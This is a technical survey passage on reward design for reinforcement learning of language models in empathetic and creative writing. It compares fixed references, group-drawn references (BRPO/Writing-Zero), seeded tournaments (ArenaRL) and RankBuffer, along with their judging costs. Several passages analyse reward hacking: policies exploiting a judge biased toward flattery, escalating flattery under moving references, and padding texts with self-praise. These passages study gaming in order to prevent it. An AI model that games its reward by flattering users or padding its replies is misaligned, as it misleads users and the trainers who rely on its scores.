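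This loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the human texts or other data they should match, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Some of the lost variety also consists of bad replies, and losing those does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues separated this harmless loss from the rest by measuring variety only among correct answers. When they left out wrong answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming tasks and 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The same separation would be much harder for empathetic replies, because someone would have to decide which of the lost replies were good.

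The main argument for a win-against-reference reward is that it does not require any particular wording. A reply about the dog, a reply about the sister's remark and an offer to talk about something else can all beat R, and each one that does earns the same reward. With a perfectly consistent judge, the best policy under a KL penalty would produce them in the same relative proportions as the starting model. A reward for resemblance to R would penalise all three for differing from R.

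A policy can stop producing varied answers even when the reward accepts many. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) examines tasks where a program accepts any of several correct solutions. On one task, PantryPlan, smaller models trained with two standard objectives ended with almost no variety among their correct solutions. The reward did not favour one solution over another, so the narrowing came from the training procedure. This agrees with the derivation by Rad and colleagues, in which the most common winning style gradually replaces the others when there is no KL penalty.

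In empathetic dialogue, a judge whose verdicts vary also pushes the policy toward a single style, because the style that wins most often has the highest expected reward. The nearest evidence from dialogue training is PEER, whose policy grew repetitive late in training. But only part of PEER's reward came from comparing replies with a reference, so that comparison may not have caused the repetition.

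A user who sees one reply at a time may not notice that everyone else gets the same kind. The loss of variety still affects her if she returns often or needs the style that disappeared. Reserved users are more likely to lose out, because a style that suits a minority starts with fewer wins. Once restrained replies no longer appear in the policy's rollouts, even a judge that recognises these users' needs cannot reward such replies.

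## Using several references, or the model's own replies

A fixed reference stops providing a useful training signal once nearly every rollout beats it. To fix this, trainers have tried comparing each rollout with several references of different quality, so that some remain hard to beat late in training. They have also tried using the policy's own latest replies as references, since these improve as the policy does.

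### Several fixed references

*Tournament Style RL*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses several references for tasks such as writing stories, telling jokes, giving supportive advice and designing web pages. Before training, the trainers collect a small set of references that range from poor to good, and rank them. During training, a judge compares each rollout with every reference, and the reward is the share of these comparisons that the rollout wins. With *K* references $z_1, \dots, z_K$,

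$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\,y \succ z_k\,]$$

The formula does not use the ranking, which presumably serves to check that the references cover a wide range.

Suppose the trainers have five references for the user whose dog died. The weakest tells her she can get another dog, the second is a generic list of coping steps, and the third is R. The fourth also acknowledges that the sister's remark was hurtful, and the fifth does the same and invites her to talk about the dog. The table shows two groups of four rollouts, one from early in training and one from late.

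| Stage | References each rollout beats | Advantages with R alone | Advantages with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Late | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

With R alone, every early rollout loses and every late one wins, so the policy learns nothing from either group. Using five references produces different rewards within each group, but only two of the five contribute to the differences. The early rollouts all lose to the three best references, and the late ones all beat the three worst. Those comparisons add the same amount to every reward in the group, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Once every rollout beats the fifth reference, the policy again learns nothing.

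Using several references also reduces the effect of a judge's occasional mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly decides that one of the two middling late rollouts loses to R. With R alone, that rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, so the whole update comes from the mistake. With five references, its reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and its advantage from 0 to −0.90, but the best rollout's advantage, +1.51, is still the largest in magnitude.

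Extra references can, however, strengthen the incentive to exploit a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge overrates flattery, reply C may beat all five references while reply A beats four. With R alone, both would earn the full reward, but the graded reward puts C ahead of A.

*Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same reward on general instructions. They used the number of references a rollout beats instead of the share, which makes no difference in GRPO. They sampled their references from one fixed model and did not select them to cover a range of quality. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a judge of the same size, which they trained on 40,500 human preferences.

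| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Wins against other rollouts in the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Wins against fixed references | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |

The single reference in the second row was the current policy's own most probable reply. After a judge reasons in writing, its probability is often near 0 or 1, so the reward resembles a plain win or loss. Counting wins against several references worked better on all three benchmarks. Results improved with more references, and 8 or 16 already brought substantial gains. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because so many samples from one model contain few new kinds of reply.

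A second team got a much worse result from fixed references. *RankBuffer* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset, using the dataset's seven ranked replies to each prompt as references. The policy averaged 51.6 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.1 when the judge scored each rollout from 0 to 10 and 57.7 when the judge compared the rollouts with one another.

The policy's replies had probably become better than most of the seven references, which would make those references of little use. In another run, the same team added some of the policy's replies to the reference set during training. After one pass through the prompts, replies that had ranked above the best existing reference made up 71% of the top tenth of the scale.

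### A reference drawn from the group

Jia and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing the reference from the group of rollouts itself. They call their algorithm Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, or BRPO, and used it to train Writing-Zero, a creative-writing model, directly from Qwen3-32B-Base, without first fine-tuning it on examples. A training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of replies to a prompt, for example 16.
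2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares the replies with this reference. Each time it writes criteria suited to the prompt, then a critique, then a score from 0 to 10 for each text.
4. A reply earns 1 if it scores higher than the reference in every vote, and −1 otherwise. This number is the advantage, with no further normalisation.
5. The algorithm drops the prompt if the rewards are too lopsided, meaning that the absolute value of their sum, divided by the group size, exceeds 0.6. A group of 16 survives if it has between 4 and 12 wins.

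Suppose the group contains replies A, B and C, and the judge prefers A to C and C to B. If the algorithm draws B, A and C both earn 1. If it draws C, A earns 1 and B earns −1. If it draws A, B and C both earn −1. C's reward therefore depends on the draw, but over many draws it averages 0, compared with 1 for A and −1 for B. On average, BRPO rewards each reply for its win rate against the current policy, and it estimates that rate from a single opponent.

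A reference from the current policy cannot become too easy, because it is on average exactly as good as the replies it meets.

### Whether the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues skip GRPO's normalisation on the ground that their advantages already have an expected value of zero. The argument rests on symmetry. The reference and the reply come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to win. But a tie, or a split between several votes, counts as a loss for the reply. Let *t* be the probability that a comparison has no clear winner. The reply then wins with probability (1 − *t*)/2, and its expected reward is

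$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{1-t}{2} - \frac{1+t}{2} = -t$$

The claim therefore holds only if every comparison has a clear winner. Exact ties are probably rare because the judge gives scores with decimals, but split votes may not be. If two votes disagree on 20% of pairs, replies win 40% of the time and the average advantage is −0.2. As written, the formula also applies to the reference, which is part of the group and cannot outscore itself, so the reference gets −1 and the average falls a little further.

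The negative average probably does little harm. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, so training cannot make every reply less likely, and a constant added to every advantage cancels out over many samples. The constant still adds noise, and clipping makes the cancellation inexact. The treatment of ties has a more lasting effect, because a reply as good as the reference gets the same −1 as the worst reply in the group.

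Individual groups can also be far from balanced, even when the expected value is zero. With a perfectly consistent judge and a group of 16, the random reference is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixteenth, so the number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 15. The filter keeps 9 of these 16 cases and discards the other 7 (44%) solely because of which reference was drawn. A real judge makes mistakes that even out the wins, so the loss should be smaller. In a group that the filter keeps with 12 wins, the best reply and the twelfth best get the same reward.

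Dropping the normalisation limits the weight given to a single win, which may be a mistake. If one reply out of 16 wins, GRPO would give it an advantage of +3.87, while BRPO gives no reply more than +1. The filter would remove this group anyway.

### How well Writing-Zero worked

Jia and colleagues compared Writing-Zero with a model trained from the same starting point using GRPO and a scalar reward model. They also applied both methods to a model they had already fine-tuned, and called the BRPO version Writing-R1. WritingBench is a public test. A separate scalar model, trained on human preferences between replies to the 211 prompts of the in-house test, scored that test.

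| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | scalar reward, GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model | scalar reward, GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned model | BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

A different method scores higher on each test. Jia and colleagues dismiss the 8.87 because replies from that run had become largely unreadable early in training, which WritingBench evidently did not penalise. That is a good reason to distrust WritingBench for that model. But the scalar run from the fine-tuned model also beat its BRPO counterpart on WritingBench, and they report no such breakdown in that run.

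The base model trained with a scalar reward also added far more padding to its texts than Writing-Zero did, mostly explanations of how well the texts met the request.

People compared only the versions that started from the fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, they preferred Writing-R1 to the fine-tuned model 47 times, preferred the fine-tuned model 13 times and called the rest equal. Against the scalar-trained version, Writing-R1 won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. The first result shows a real improvement, but the second is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur almost one time in five if the two versions were equally good. The strongest evidence that BRPO beats a scalar reward is therefore the in-house score, which a model assigns.

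BRPO did this with a judge that was less accurate than the scalar model. On 1,036 pairs of creative texts, Writing-Zero's judge agreed with the human choice 57.5% of the time, and the scalar model agreed 64.7% of the time. On everyday writing such as text messages, the figures were 54.8% and 62.8%. The judge had trained on far fewer pairs than the scalar model. Jia and colleagues had to stop its training early because a filter like DAPO's was discarding over 95% of the prompts.

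An accuracy of 57.5% is not far above guessing. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, Youden's index is only 0.15, but it is positive, so the model of Rad and colleagues still predicts slow improvement. As with Echo-N1's judges, accuracy on test pairs was a poor guide to training results. The judge changed along with the algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the temporary reference.

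Asking the judge twice and requiring a win both times raised the in-house score only from 3.84 to 3.86. On the test pairs, a majority of eight votes raised the judge's accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2%. Most of its mistakes evidently recur from vote to vote, so more votes cannot correct them.

Jia and colleagues first considered using one of the better replies from an earlier round as the next reference. They write that it soon became too weak as the policy improved, so the policy was being compared with an outdated version of itself. This is the main argument for drawing a new reference each time, but they give no figures for the trial, which would have been the most direct comparison of a fresh reference with a stale one.

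### Ranking the whole group

Comparing replies with one random opponent ignores much of the information a group of replies could provide. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that Writing-Zero's reward only sorts replies into two classes. They instead rank the whole group and base each reply's reward on its rank. They mainly apply this method to AI agents that plan trips or research a subject, but they also test it on creative writing.

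They argue against scoring replies one at a time. When they had a judge score the same group of answers repeatedly, one answer's score varied between rounds about as much as scores varied between answers. As a policy improves, its answers grow more alike, and the judge gives nearly all of them, say, between 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies differences that are mostly noise.

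The most thorough remedy is to compare every reply with every other and rank them by their share of wins, which takes *G*(*G* − 1)/2 comparisons for a group of *G* replies. A knockout tournament needs only *G* − 1, but the draw can distort the ranking. If eight replies enter a random bracket, the best two meet in the first round one time in seven, and the second best then finishes no higher than fifth.

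ArenaRL therefore seeds the tournament. The policy writes one reply by always choosing the most probable next token, and the judge compares each of the other replies with it. The scores from these comparisons determine the seeding. The bracket then pairs the top seed with the bottom seed, the second with the second from the bottom, and so on. Replies eliminated later rank higher, and the average score from earlier comparisons breaks ties between replies eliminated in the same round. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and ArenaRL adds the two scores to offset position bias.

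*RankBuffer*, which also rewards rank, shows how to turn a complete order into rewards. With $q_i$ for the number of replies ranked below reply *i*,

$$r_i = -1 + \frac{2q_i}{G-1}$$

The worst reply gets a reward of −1, the best gets 1, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, the group-relative advantages therefore always range from −1.53 to +1.53. With raw scores, a padded reply with an extremely high score would dominate the update, but this fixed range prevents that.

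Ranking does not solve the noise problem, however. If eight condolence messages are equally good, the judge must still rank them, and the update uses that arbitrary ranking as it would any other. Ranking helps only if the judge distinguishes similar replies better when it reads them side by side.

Comparing every pair reveals cycles in the judge's preferences that comparisons with a single reference miss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues ask the judge for several votes on each pair, accept the best-supported preferences first, and reject any weaker one that would complete a cycle. The resulting order agrees with most of the votes, though a cycle may mean that no single order is right.

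Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, use tournaments only where another reward gives no signal. They train on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. If some rollouts in a group are right and others wrong, they keep the checker's reward. If all are right or all wrong, a judge compares the reasoning in each new rollout with that in the best, median and worst rollouts finished so far, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. In their tests, this raised results by 7.6% on average over training with the checker alone, and training was 27% to 41% faster.

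### The cost of judging

Every comparison takes a call to the judge. The table gives the number of comparisons for one group of replies.

| Method | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reference | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Five fixed references | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| ArenaRL's seeded tournament | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| Every pair in the group | 28 | 120 | 2,016 |

Writing-Zero needs one fewer comparison than a method with a fixed reference, because its reference is one of the replies in the group. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares every pair of replies separately on each of several criteria, so four criteria would take 112 comparisons for a group of eight. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the count for every method, which would bring the MatrixReward example to 224.

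Wang, Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed references as a way to save judge calls. But for a group of *G* rollouts, fixed references require fewer comparisons than comparing every pair only if there are fewer than (*G* − 1)/2 of them. With eight rollouts the limit is three, and using eight references would take 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. With 64 rollouts, the limit is 31. A practical advantage of fixed references is that all comparisons can run at once, whereas each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one.

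*RankBuffer* reduces the number of judge calls by keeping old comparisons. For each prompt, it stores a few replies in order of quality. In one call, the judge reads the stored replies and one new rollout and decides where the rollout belongs in the order. If two or more rollouts belong in the same place, the judge ranks them in another call. *RankBuffer* then adds some of the new rollouts to the stored set and removes stored replies that no longer have any rollouts near them.

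The next table shows the team's comparison of several methods, all using the same policy and judge, eight rollouts per prompt and 200 training steps. Before training, the policy averaged 35.0 on the four benchmarks.

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each rollout | 53.1 | 31,374 |
| Wins against seven fixed references | 51.6 | 218,914 |
| Wins against every other rollout | 57.7 | 104,028 |
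| ArenaRL | 57.5 | 101,388 |
| RankBuffer | 57.3 | 36,861 |

ArenaRL saved almost no calls over the all-pairs method here because it judged each pair in both orders, while the all-pairs method judged each pair only once. RankBuffer made about a third as many calls as either. Its calls are longer because each contains all the stored replies, and it used 3.5 times as many tokens as separate scoring but 43% fewer than ArenaRL.

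The differences among the last three scores are too small to matter. The team's second all-pairs method made nearly the same comparisons but converted them into rewards differently, and it scored 56.4. A gap of 1.3 points can therefore come from implementation details or chance. Only the method with seven fixed references did clearly worse, using the most calls and getting the lowest score.

### Fixed or moving references

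References taken from the policy's current replies stay informative as the policy changes. When the judge compares every pair and always names a winner, replies win exactly half their comparisons on average, however good the group is. The average reward therefore cannot show whether the policy is getting better or worse, so Jia and colleagues needed their separate scoring model to follow Writing-Zero's progress.

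All the replies in a group can therefore lose the same quality. Suppose all eight replies to the grieving user go straight to questions about the dog without acknowledging her loss. A judge who compares two of them has no reason to mention the omission, because both replies share it. Comparing a reply with a fixed reference such as R, which acknowledges the loss, makes the omission easy to notice.

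Using the model's own replies as references would not help if the judge had the wrong preference. A judge that favors flattery will prefer a flattering reply whether it is compared with R or with another rollout. With a fixed R, a consistent judge and a win-or-loss reward, extra flattery earns nothing once the reply beats R. Moving references remove that limit. If the more flattering of two replies always wins, the policy becomes more flattering, its replies become the new references, and the next reply has to flatter more to win. Only the KL penalty would then limit the flattery.

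Writing-Zero shows that such an escalation isn't inevitable. Its final replies averaged 1,292 in length, close to the 1,251 of the team's fine-tuned model, and contained less self-explanation. Its judge apparently did not reward length or self-praise strongly enough to cause one. Flattery might be harder to limit, because the user's approval is part of what a judge of empathy assesses.

*RankBuffer* comes closest to a direct test of fixed against changing references. The stored replies kept changing throughout two of its runs, while in two others the team froze them after the first of four passes through the prompts.

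| Source of the first references | Updated throughout | Frozen after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| The policy's own early rollouts | 55.3 | 56.5 |

Updating the references helped when the first ones came from Nectar and hurt when they came from the policy. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. Even the frozen sets were fairly recent, since the Nectar set already included some of the policy's replies when the team froze it. Four passes may also be too few for good references to go stale.

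These runs could not have revealed much drift in any case, because the same model judged the rollouts in training and scored all four benchmarks. A policy that had drifted towards that model's preferences would have scored higher. *ArenaRL* and *RRC* also tested general tasks rather than conversations with people in distress.

A trainer can use more than one kind of reference. The switch in *Reasoning Arena* would also work with R in place of the program that checks answers. When some rollouts in a group beat R and others lose, the policy would learn from those results, and R would supply an outside standard. When all of them win or all lose, the judge would compare them with one another, so the group would still produce a signal. In groups where every rollout beats R, only the requirement to keep beating R would hold the policy to the outside standard. No published study appears to have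 tried this combination in empathetic dialogue.
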